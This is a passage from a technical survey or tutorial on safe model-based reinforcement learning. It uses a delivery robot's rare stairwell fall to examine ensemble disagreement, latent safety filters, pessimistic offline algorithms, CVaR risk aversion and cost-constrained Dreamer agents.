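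The direct evidence for this pull is a set of two-dimensional plots of the best run for each task. In these plots, rollouts from unfamiliar starts moved into the main flow of those from familiar starts. In a similar plot for an ensemble that predicted a robot's physical state instead of a latent state, the rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable. Berger and colleagues caution that this analysis is qualitative and provides observations, not definitive findings.

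Comparing error with disagreement gives stronger evidence, though the paper presents the comparison as curves without a numerical effect size. The unfamiliar starts were chosen for their high disagreement, which probably makes its later drop look larger, because extreme values are usually followed by more ordinary ones. This selection effect cannot explain the result from familiar starts, where error grew while disagreement stayed flat. None of the four tasks tested a rare accident.

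For the delivery robot, this drift could turn an imagined crossing of a wet floor into a crossing of a dry one. If disagreement is ten times its normal level for two steps of a 50-step rollout and normal for the rest, the average is only 1.36 times normal. The builder should record the highest reading instead of the average, or end the rollout at the first high reading.

Liu and colleagues found instead that disagreement among their five small networks, which predicted the encoding of the next image, rose with rollout depth on all four of their benchmarks. Part of the rise may have occurred because the agent earned a bonus for reaching states with high disagreement. They plotted disagreement by depth but not the corresponding error, so their results don't contradict the finding that disagreement and error can diverge.

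The program used ensemble disagreement to filter imagined rollouts. It flagged a state if disagreement was more than two standard deviations above the running average for that depth, and it discarded any rollout with at least a quarter of its states flagged. A warning that lasts two or three steps would not be enough to discard a 16-step rollout, because at least four states would have to be flagged.

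The car in CARLA drove 502 metres on average with both the filter and the exploration bonus, compared with 391 for the unmodified DreamerV3. But crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064. If that measure adds up over an episode, both versions had about the same crash intensity per metre. Discarding a rollout keeps bad predictions out of training, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid the place where the model failed.

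### A safety filter that uses disagreement

A filter can instead treat high disagreement as a failure and try to avoid it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one such filter, UNISafe, which checks each action that a policy or human operator proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe.

They first train a Dreamer-style world model on a fixed log with failure labels, then freeze it. A separate ensemble learns to predict the next latent state from the current latent state and action. Its disagreement u is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. This parallels the variance split and accounts for predicted noise. If two members' means differ by 1 centimetre, u is about 0.12 when both predict a standard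 deviation of 1 centimetre, but only 0.001 when both predict 10 centimetres.

The filter gives each latent state z a safety margin,

m(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ is negative for a known kind of failure, ε is the disagreement threshold and κ is a positive constant. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value is

V(z, u) = min{m(z, u), max over actions of V(z′, u′)}.

The value is negative if the robot cannot avoid a state with a negative margin. Because the formula takes a minimum over time, one high disagreement reading is enough to make the value negative, even if disagreement later fades. When the value after a proposed action is too low, a fallback policy takes over. If the fallback's action also causes high disagreement, the robot stops.

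The filter also recalculates disagreement from new camera images at every real step, and Berger and colleagues found the signal informative at this short range. But the filter's value function learns from imagined rollouts of up to 20 or 30 steps, so drift could still affect it.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cutoff from held-out data with a statistical guarantee. In a simulated block-pulling task, they used 100 held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. For each one, they found the level that 95 per cent of its disagreement readings stayed below. They then sorted the 100 levels and took number

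⌈0.95 × (100 + 1)⌉ = 96.

A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping at least 95 per cent of its readings below the threshold. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a hazard will exceed the threshold, because the calculation uses no information about unfamiliar hazards.

The first test used a simulated car and 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the failure region. Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were unsafe and compare the filter's judgements with the truth:

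| Disagreement threshold | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 43% | 2% |
| 0.3 lower | 96% | 15% |

An alternative detector that used only how common a latent state was in the training data recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states. Using the action as well raised this to 87 per cent. This fits the drift in *Biased Dreams*, because a predicted state can look familiar even when the action that led to it was unfamiliar.

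In a second car test, the log gradually gained random trajectories, some of which hit an obstacle. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states that the filter classified correctly:

| Share of data showing a failure | Without disagreement | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 6.7% | 97% | 97% |

Disagreement helped most when failures were scarce and added nothing once the log covered them well.

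The block-pulling task was harder. A robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, in 1,000 simulated trials per method:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Successful examples only, with disagreement | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 20% | 8% |
| Same, with variance of the means | 18% | 28% |

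The filter trained only on successful examples best matches the situation of the delivery robot when the robot's log contains no falls. It prevented about a third of the failures, so disagreement helped but did not replace failure data. The failure rates in the last two rows are similar given the number of trials, so the clearest advantage of the Jensen–Rényi measure is a higher rate of task completion.

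Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a real robot arm knock over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with a filter that relied only on the labelled failures. This is strong evidence that disagreement can help on real hardware, but the test could not measure false alarms because every replayed sequence was dangerous.

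None of these experiments isolated a rare outcome in a familiar state. The stairwell crossing has two problems that Seo and colleagues acknowledge: the model can be wrong about a familiar transition, and their single-Gaussian members may not suit systems with several distinct outcomes.

### Testing a hazard detector

A builder should set the false-alarm rate before measuring recall, the share of held-out hazards that trigger an alarm. Otherwise, almost any detector can achieve high recall with a low enough threshold. The false-alarm rate should apply to a whole rollout. If steps are independent, a rate of 1 per cent per step produces at least one false alarm in 15 per cent of 16-step rollouts and 39 per cent of 50-step rollouts.

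The builder can test the different cases by removing different parts of the log before training:

| Removed from the log | Case tested | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A hazard with recorded examples | Little disagreement, so test the predicted fall probability |
| All wet crossings | An unfamiliar state | High recall if the image shows the water |
| Only the falls on wet floors | A familiar state with a missing outcome | Recall close to the false-alarm rate |

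Every model in the ensemble, and any shared encoder, must train without the removed data. An alarm on a wet crossing that ends safely is still correct, because half of such crossings end in a fall. The builder should measure recall on all held-out wet crossings and false alarms on dry ones. A single score for all cases could hide the fact that a detector recognises every unfamiliar floor but never warns of a missing outcome.

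The test set also needs enough separate hazards. If a detector catches 27 of 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 73 to 98 per cent, and the interval is wider if many of the 30 come from the same day.

To measure recall by horizon, the builder can start rollouts 1, 5, 15 and 50 steps before each hazard and feed in the recorded actions. The builder should set the threshold separately for each horizon to keep the false-alarm rate the same, because disagreement may rise or fall with depth even when nothing is wrong. An alarm should count only if it leaves time to act, so if the robot needs five steps to brake, an alarm two steps before the edge is a miss.

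Wang and colleagues separate failures in estimating uncertainty from failures in planning, where the warning is accurate but the planner doesn't use it. The builder should therefore first test the detector without the planner, then check whether its alarms change the robot's actions.

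## Training policies pessimistically inside an imperfect model

A hazard alarm helps only if it changes what the robot does. When a policy trains on imagined rollouts, the builder can lower the predicted return wherever the model is uncertain, or assume worse dynamics than the model predicts. Both forms of pessimism are common in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed log without new trials.

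### Why training finds the model's errors

Pessimism is a response to model exploitation, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines precisely. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

A model that omits the fall is exploitable in this sense, because the shortcut is better than going round in the model (+1 against 0) but worse in reality (−1.001 against 0).

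The paper proves that exploitable pairs are almost unavoidable. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy set that includes some policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. It also assumes that returns differ between policies, both in reality and in the model. Under these assumptions, the model either ranks all policies in their true order or strictly reverses at least one pair. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent such reversals.

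The proof compares which small changes to a policy raise its return in reality and in the model. If these changes differ for any policy, some change raises the return in one and lowers it in the other. Otherwise, reality and the model rank all policies identically.

An inaccurate model can still rank two routes correctly, as it does when it estimates the shortcut's fall probability as 0.0008 instead of 0.001. This gets harder with more routes. Suppose a second shortcut has a fall probability of 0.00095, which the model estimates correctly. The second shortcut's true value is higher than the first's (−0.90 against −1.001), but the model values the first at −0.60 and so ranks it higher. This reversal does no harm, because the robot should take neither shortcut. The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it or that it will do much harm.

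### From a probability error to a value error

A model that omits the fall moves a probability of 0.001 from an outcome worth −2,000 to one worth 1. It therefore overestimates the value by 0.001 × 2,001 = 2.001, giving +1 instead of −1.001.

Errors grow when the robot makes many decisions. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's outcome probabilities and the real ones, over all states and actions. Let R be the range of possible rewards, h = 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and D the largest value error for any policy. At each step, we can pair the real and predicted outcomes so that they match with probability at least 1 − δ, which leaves an error of at most γD. When they don't match, the error is at most Rh, because no two returns differ by more than that. So

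D ≤ (1 − δ)γD + δRh,

which rearranges to

D ≤ δRh²/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If rewards depend only on the state and action, the bound is multiplied by γ, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example that reaches this smaller bound. The next table applies the general bound to a case where the model omits the fall and the robot takes the shortcut at every step until it falls.

| γ | Effective horizon | Actual value error | Upper bound |
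|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.001 | 2.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19.9 | 198 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 191 | 18,200 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 584 | 167,000 |

The bound is loose here because it allows for the penalty of 2,000 for falling to recur at every later step, whereas this robot's episode ends at the first fall.

The paper also derives a "safe horizon", the longest effective horizon at which one policy cannot beat another by more than a chosen tolerance in reality while losing to it by more than that tolerance in the model. With δ = 0.001, a reward range of 2,001 and a tolerance of 10, the safe horizon is only about 2.8 steps. In places the log never covers, δ could be close to 1. Most builders therefore cannot get a guarantee for all policies, so practical methods try to keep the policy away from the places where the model is worst.

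### Four pessimistic algorithms

*MOPO* (2020) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program trains an ensemble on the log, generates short rollouts from logged states, and trains the policy on the reduced rewards. *MOPO* proves that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where u is small, provided u never understates the model's error. If u were the true total variation error, λ = 2,001 would give the shortcut its correct value, 1 − 2,001 × 0.001 = −1.001.

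In practice u is a heuristic. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original experiments set u to the largest noise level that any ensemble member predicted. This choice also penalises randomness that the model has learned correctly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the usual choice in MOPO-style methods.

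MOReL, also from 2020, uses disagreement to end rollouts. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that it measures the largest distance between any two ensemble members' predictions and compares this with a threshold calculated from the log. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the rollout moves to a low-reward absorbing state, which it can never leave. Otherwise, the rollout continues as the model predicts. The policy therefore learns to avoid actions that lead to strong disagreement.

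COMBO (2021) needs no uncertainty estimate. It trains a critic Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in state s, on a mixture of logged and imagined data. Its loss has the form

β(average Q in rollouts − average Q in the log) + ½ × average (Q − y)²,

where y is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q = y − β(ρ − d)/m,

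where ρ, d and m are the frequencies of that state and action in the rollouts, the log and the mixture. COMBO therefore lowers the value of whatever the policy does more often in imagination than earlier operators did in reality.

*RAMBO-RL* (2022) makes the model itself adversarial. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes the method, RAMBO, as a game in which the policy tries to raise the return and the model tries to lower it while still predicting the log accurately. Training alternates between the two. The model's loss is roughly

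λĴ(π) − average log-likelihood of the log.

Where there are few data, the model can become more hostile at little cost.

### An unfamiliar floor and a missing fall

These methods work best where the log has little data. Suppose the log contains almost no crossings of a damp floor. Four of five ensemble members predict no fall there, and the fifth predicts one with probability 0.001. The shortcut's average value is +0.60, so a policy trained without pessimism crosses. The members' value estimates have a standard deviation of 0.80, so a MOPO penalty on this disagreement with λ = 1 lowers the value to −0.20, and the robot goes around. MOReL also avoids the crossing if its threshold is low enough, and COMBO and RAMBO have few logged crossings to counteract their pessimism about the shortcut.

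On the familiar dry floor with no recorded falls, all five members agree on a fall probability of zero, so MOPO's disagreement penalty is zero and MOReL lets the rollout continue. COMBO makes no correction if the policy crosses the floor as often as the operators in the log did. If those operators usually went around it, a large β would make the policy more likely to do the same, which would help, but only because the operators happened to be careful.

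RAMBO could in principle introduce the missing fall. If the model gives it probability q, the loss on a fall-free log is

λ(1 − 2,001q) − ln(1 − q).

When λ is below 1/2,001, this is smallest at q = 0. With λ = 0.001, it is smallest at q = 0.5, so the model predicts a fall on half of all crossings. Only a very narrow range of λ gives a fall probability near 0.001. The model must also be able to represent a fall as a separate outcome.

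Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe the general form of these conservative methods as

max over π of min over M̂ in 𝓜 of J_M̂(π),

where 𝓜 is a set of models consistent with the log. If every model in 𝓜 has to match the logged frequencies wherever there are data, the dry floor's fall probability is fixed at zero. The worst case then contains no fall either. A builder has to allow for sampling error in familiar states too, for example with the 3/N rule:

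| Allowed fall probabilities | Basis for the set | Worst-case value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | Five members that agree | +1 |
| 0 to 0.0003 | 10,000 crossings, counted as independent | +0.40 |
| 0 to 0.001 | Just wide enough for the true rate | −1.001 |
| 0 to 0.003 | 1,000 independent crossings | −5.0 |
| 0 to 0.03 | 10,000 crossings on 100 separate days | −59 |

The long way is worth 0, so the robot takes the shortcut in the first two rows and the long way in the others. The second and last rows could describe the same log, and the last is correct if the floor's condition changes only from day to day.

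An uncertainty set that is equally wide everywhere can also fail. If the worst case adds a 0.001 chance of a 2,000-point loss to both routes, the expected return drops to −2 for the long way and −1.001 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the shortcut. Pessimism has to lower the dangerous route's value more than the safe route's, which requires some knowledge of where a fall is possible.

The measure of distance also matters. Suppose the set contains every model m within a fixed KL divergence of the fitted model P̂, defined as Σ m ln(m/P̂). If P̂ assigns zero probability to a fall, any model with falls is infinitely far away, and no finite radius includes it. With total variation distance, a radius of 0.001 can include models with a fall probability of up to 0.001.

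Filtering rollouts has the same limit as penalising them. In *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, Lyu, Li and Lu (2022) built a two-dimensional task in which entering a central danger zone ended the episode with a reward of −3. A log of 10,000 random steps had no transitions that began inside the zone, but a model trained on it generated many such transitions. They removed these by keeping only predictions on which a forward and a backward model agreed. The filter keeps invented data out of training, but the policy still has to rely on logged steps that ended in the zone to learn that it is dangerous.

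### Results on offline benchmarks

Later methods have outperformed all four algorithms. Ni and colleagues list average scores on twelve datasets of simulated walking and running from the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is roughly expert performance. COMBO averaged 66.8, RAMBO 68.9 and MOPO 70.3, while VIPO, the best method in their table, averaged 83.6.

Small differences in such tables mean little. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) reports the same average for RAMBO, 68.9, but only 36.2 for MOPO. The version of MOPO therefore affects the scores far more than the choice between MOPO and RAMBO.

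Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms while counting the real trials used for tuning. They trained 20 policies per algorithm with randomly chosen settings, then simulated a team that picks among eight of them by running one episode at a time. On every dataset outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower and failed to beat behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions. The world model was only part of the cause. When they kept MOPO's model but changed the method that trains the policy, the new combination beat all three on six of nine datasets.

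These benchmarks are also poor tests of rare hazards, because they score average return. Jackson and colleagues say they took the rule for ending an episode directly from the environment's code, as earlier model-based methods did, so that results would be comparable. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, that code defines what counts as a fall. The problem is harder when the model has to learn this, as in Singh's walking robots.

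### The cost of caution and the size of the penalty

A large penalty can make doing nothing the best policy. If the long way is slightly unfamiliar and its value drops from 0 to −0.2, the robot does better to stay parked, which is worth 0. For the same reason, a policy can prefer to end the episode, as one of Singh's walking policies did. Suppose walking earns 1 per step and the penalty is 1.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, walking indefinitely is worth −50, so the policy will prefer to fall unless falling is worth less than −50. MOReL's absorbing state avoids this problem only if its reward is low enough.

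Ni and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size on their own algorithm, NEUBAY, which normally has no penalty:

| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit (robot hand) | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

They had tuned the other settings without a penalty, which favours the first row. The averages also hide large differences, so a weight that works on one task can't safely be copied to another. On one dataset for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

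NEUBAY maximises the average return over plausible models instead of the worst-case return, and its policy can adapt as it gathers experience. Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two slot machines, only one of which appears in the logged data. A heavily penalised agent always plays the familiar machine, while a NEUBAY agent tries the other and switches to it if it pays better. Such experimentation is riskier at a stairwell, where one bad trial can destroy the robot.

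Averaging can still be cautious if the probabilities reflect the actual uncertainty. With a uniform prior on the fall rate, the average estimate after N crossings without a fall is 1/(N + 2). The robot would go round until it had data from about 2,000 such crossings, compared with about 6,000 under the 95 per cent worst case. A robot that averaged over an ensemble whose members all predicted a fall rate of zero would cross immediately.

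Most published methods choose their penalty by testing policies in the real environment. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) found that MOPO was not particularly strong when its model was selected using validation data, but improved with a small number of real trials. When a hazard is rare, such trials can favour the wrong policy. A policy that takes the shortcut has a 98 per cent chance of making twenty crossings without a fall, so it will probably score +1 every time and beat the policy that goes round.

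Jackson and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their hopping task. Some "distractor policies" had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum, and testing each policy only once made the selection procedure more likely to pick them.

A builder can instead calculate the penalty by multiplying the loss from a fall by the highest fall rate consistent with the log. With 1,000 independent crossings and no falls, the penalty is 0.003 × 2,001, or about 6. This calculation needs no real trials, but it needs a list of hazards and an accurate count of independent crossings.

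### How long the rollouts should be

Short rollouts limit accumulated model error, but they rely more on the critic. For a rollout of H steps, the estimated return is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴQ,

where Q is the critic's estimate at the last state. With γ = 0.99, the critic's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Jackson and colleagues report that MOPO got its best results with rollouts of only 0.5 to 1 per cent of an episode. MOReL's reported rollouts covered about half an episode, but only after extensive tuning.

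Ni and colleagues removed the fixed limit on rollout length and stopped each rollout when disagreement exceeded the highest level in the log. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of rollouts then ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile shortened the rollouts and reduced the average D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5, because the critic greatly overestimated returns. This is good evidence against short rollouts in methods without a penalty, but weaker evidence against them in methods with one.

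Stopping a rollout does not by itself teach the policy to avoid the region where it stopped. When NEUBAY stops a rollout, it uses the critic to estimate the remaining return, so an optimistic critic can still make that unknown region look attractive. MOReL instead replaces the rest of the rollout with a bad outcome. Both methods depend on disagreement rising when the model's predictions are wrong, but it failed to rise in the latent rollouts that Berger and colleagues tested.

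### Repairing the model with human preferences

Pessimism leaves the model's errors in place. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct them by asking which of two imagined transitions is more physically realistic. If the model gives the transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, the training loss treats

p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

as the probability that a person prefers the first. The question has to be about realism, because someone judging success might prefer a robot that reaches its goal through a wall. RENEW starts its comparisons from states with high ensemble disagreement, where exploitation is most likely.

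In 10 × 10 mazes, RENEW used 1,600 preference labels to raise the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. Starting the comparisons from uniformly chosen states gave 93.2 per cent. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, while uniform choice made it worse. Preferences are an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch, since matching the results of 1,000 ordinary transitions took around a million labels. A program with access to the true dynamics supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with human judgements.

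RENEW is better suited to correcting impossible predictions than to learning how often rare events occur. People can easily reject a rollout in which the robot floats over the stairs, but a safe crossing and a fall are both realistic. If people always chose the safe crossing, training would push the probability of a fall towards zero. If they chose each equally often, training would push the two probabilities towards equality. To teach the model the true rate, they would have to choose the fall once in 1,000 comparisons. RENEW would also seldom select rollouts on the dry floor for comparison, because the models in the ensemble make similar predictions there.

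## Planning against the worst imagined outcomes

Pessimism lowers an action's value where the model is unreliable. Risk aversion lowers it where the model predicts very bad outcomes, even if the prediction is reliable. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst given fraction of outcomes. For a return Z and a fraction α, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

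CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the return that a share u of outcomes does not exceed. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible return.

At the stairwell, the worst 1 per cent of crossings consists of all the falls (0.1 per cent) and enough safe crossings to make up the other 0.9 per cent. The shortcut's CVaR at this level is therefore

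(0.001 × −2,000 + 0.009 × 1)/0.01 = −199.1.

The next table gives the shortcut's CVaR under the true fall probability, under a model that understates it a hundredfold, and under a model that omits the fall.

| Worst share of outcomes | True probability, 0.001 | Model predicts 0.00001 | Model omits the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (average) | −1.001 | +0.98 | +1 |
| 10% | −19.0 | +0.80 | +1 |
| 1% | −199.1 | −1.001 | +1 |
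| 0.1% | −2,000 | −19.0 | +1 |

CVaR in effect multiplies the predicted probability of a fall by 1/α, until falls make up the whole tail. At α = 1 per cent, this exactly cancels a hundredfold underestimate. But risk aversion acts only on outcomes the model can produce, so the model that omits the fall still gives +1 at every level of α.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) derives the same multiplier for a driving planner. Its world model supplies two branches for each scene. If the worse branch has probability p below α, it gets weight p/α in training.

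A program can easily get this calculation wrong. A common shorthand for CVaR is the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile, but the 1 per cent quantile of the shortcut is +1, so this takes in every crossing and gives −1.001. Counting only returns strictly below the quantile gives −2,000. For distinct outcomes, Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ν of { ν − (1/α) E[max(ν − Z, 0)] }.

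The maximum here is at ν = 1, which gives 1 − 100 × 0.001 × 2,001 = −199.1.

### Ranking action sequences by their worst rollouts

A planner can use CVaR by generating many rollouts of each action sequence and ranking the sequences by the mean return of their worst rollouts. In a sampling planner such as PETS, this mean replaces the average over all particles.

Tail estimates are unreliable because they use very few rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the worst 1 per cent is a single rollout. About 90 per cent of batches contain no fall and give an estimate of +1. The rest give −2,000, so no batch comes close to the true value of −199.1.

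Comparing several sequences makes this worse. Suppose two action sequences both take the shortcut, with slightly different steering. The chance that both batches of 100 contain a fall is 0.9 per cent, so the planner nearly always finds at least one crossing that looks safe. If the model outputs the fall's probability, the program can avoid this problem by calculating CVaR directly from it.

Published planners use sample sizes in this range. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tested planners for partly hidden states, using 200 particles and four seconds of planning per step. An event with probability 0.001 would be missing from 82 per cent of samples of that size. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) gives bounds on the planner's error that depend on the number of sampled branches, the planning horizon and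 α.

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes choosing the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. This can protect against a hazard only if at least one of the predicted futures contains it.

### Training a policy on its worst trajectories

A policy that trains in imagination can maximise CVaR by learning only from the worst rollouts. The usual gradient estimate averages

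∇ log π(τ) × (R(τ) − q)

over the worst α share of trajectories τ, where R(τ) is a trajectory's return, π(τ) the probability of its actions under the policy and q the α-quantile of the batch. At α = 1 per cent, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contributes ten.

Suppose that a half-trained policy takes the shortcut in 500 of the 1,000 rollouts and goes round in the others. In 61 per cent of such batches, no rollout includes a fall. The ten worst rollouts are then all ones that go round, with a return of 0, and the quantile is also 0. Every term in the gradient is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the batch. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that studies often overlook this problem because they assume continuous rewards.

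Discarding the best trajectories also slows learning, a problem that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". If the policy finds a faster safe route, that route will rarely appear among its worst rollouts. *Return Capping* (2025) instead trains on every trajectory but caps the high returns. This works because the formula for distinct outcomes doesn't depend on how far a return exceeds the level ν. Capping makes better use of the rollouts, but it can't add a fall to a batch that has none.

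### Learning the distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns, from which a program can calculate CVaR at any level. It relies on the fact that the return from a state has the same distribution as

R + γZ(S′),

where R is the immediate reward, S′ the random next state and Z(S′) the return from there.

In the categorical version, the critic assigns a probability to each return on a fixed list. The update takes the predicted distribution at the next state and replaces each return z with r + γz. It then splits the probability of each new value between the two nearest returns on the list, and trains the critic to match the result using a cross-entropy loss. Suppose the list is −2,000, −1,000, 0 and 1,000, with r = 0 and γ = 0.99. A next-state return of −2,000 becomes −1,980, so 98 per cent of its probability goes to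 −2,000 and 2 per cent to −1,000.

When R and S′ come from imagined rollouts, the critic learns the model's distribution of returns instead of the real one. If no rollout contains a fall, each update pushes the critic's probability for a return of −2,000 closer to zero.

DreamerV3's critic has this categorical form, but a builder can't simply read CVaR from it. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which keeps that critic unchanged, gives its training target as

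Rₜ^λ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁^λ],

where c indicates whether the episode continues, v is the critic's own average prediction and λ sets how much the target relies on it. A crossing just beyond the end of the rollout therefore enters every target as its average, about −1.001, instead of entering one target in a thousand as −2,000. The predicted distribution then has no tail for that crossing.

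Real data can restore some of the missing information. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on stored real trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight of imagined ones. If real and imagined trajectories include the crossing equally often, but only the real ones contain falls, the critic learns a fall probability of about 0.00023. This is below the break-even rate of 1 in 2,001 (about 0.0005), so choosing by the average would still select the shortcut, but choosing by CVaR at 1 per cent would not.

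A MuZero-style model can value the shortcut correctly at −1.001, but it returns a single next state, so the CVaR of its prediction is −1.001 at every level. Suppose the long way now has a return of −1.5 because of the time and battery it uses. A risk-averse robot should still take it, since −1.5 is better than −199.1, but with this model it takes the shortcut. Kastner and colleagues prove that models that match only average values are sufficient, in general, only for objectives that rise with the average. Matching the whole distribution of returns would suffice for any risk measure but is intractable, so their practical method matches only the statistics needed for a chosen risk measure.

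### Chance, model uncertainty and both

A risk measure can cover chance in the environment, uncertainty about the model, or both. To cover only chance, the program takes the worst tail of one model's outcomes. To cover only model uncertainty, as in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), it averages the outcomes within each plausible model and takes the worst tail of those averages. To cover both, it pools the outcomes of all the models and takes the worst tail of the pool.

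The table applies each measure to the shortcut at α = 1 per cent, with five equally weighted ensemble members.

| Situation | Predicted fall probabilities | Chance | Model uncertainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, many recorded falls | 0.001 from all five | −199.1 | −1.001 | −199.1 |
| Damp floor, almost no data | 0 from four, 0.001 from one | +1 or −199.1, depending on the member | −1.001 | −39.0 |
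| Familiar floor, no recorded falls | 0 from all five | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Aversion to model uncertainty gives only the ordinary average on the dry floor, because the ensemble members agree there. Aversion to chance works on the damp floor only if the program happens to use the one member that predicts falls. The joint measure handles both cases. None of the three accounts for a fall that is missing from the data on the familiar floor. That would require a set of models broad enough to allow for falls that nobody recorded.

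*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents a joint method called 1R2R. At each imagined step, the program draws ten candidate next states from an ensemble, ranks them by estimated value and continues from one of the worst. At α = 0.5, it picks one of the worst five with equal probability, which raises the shortcut's fall rate in the rollouts from 0.001 to 0.002. The policy trains on these rollouts mixed with logged data.

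They tested it on currency trading with a random exchange rate and on simulated HIV treatment, scoring each policy by its average return over the worst 10 per cent of runs:

| Task | Worst 10%, with risk aversion | Worst 10%, without | Average, with | Average, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 64.0 | 31.4 | 78.8 | 99.7 |
| HIV treatment | 53.9 | 41.2 | 73.5 | 56.7 |

In the currency result, average return was lower and the tail was better, as expected. The HIV comparison is harder to interpret because training without risk aversion was unstable in some runs. On simulated walkers pushed by random forces, 1R2R often had the best tail scores, but not when the data mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. In one test on such mixed data, it scored 10.8, while a method that ignores risk scored 60.2.

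These hazards were not rare. For the walkers, each evaluation averaged the worst two of 20 episodes, and 20 episodes would usually miss a one-in-a-thousand fall. Rigter and colleagues also warn that their Gaussian ensemble members don't suit dynamics with several distinct outcomes. A single Gaussian fitted to the shortcut's returns is far too optimistic about the worst 0.1 per cent of crossings, as before. It is also too cautious about the worst 10 per cent, where its CVaR is about −112 instead of about −19.

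### Constraining a separate cost

A builder can also limit harm directly instead of including it in the reward. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends DreamerV3 with a head that predicts a safety cost at each step and a critic that predicts the long-run cost. The agent maximises its predicted reward J_R while keeping its predicted cost J_C at or below a limit b.

One version plans before every action. It samples 500 action sequences, rolls each forward 15 steps and scales the predicted cost up to a full episode. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, the planner keeps those with the highest reward, and otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost. It samples new sequences around the ones it kept, repeats this for six rounds and takes the first action of the resulting sequence.

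A faster version trains a policy in imagination on

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b).

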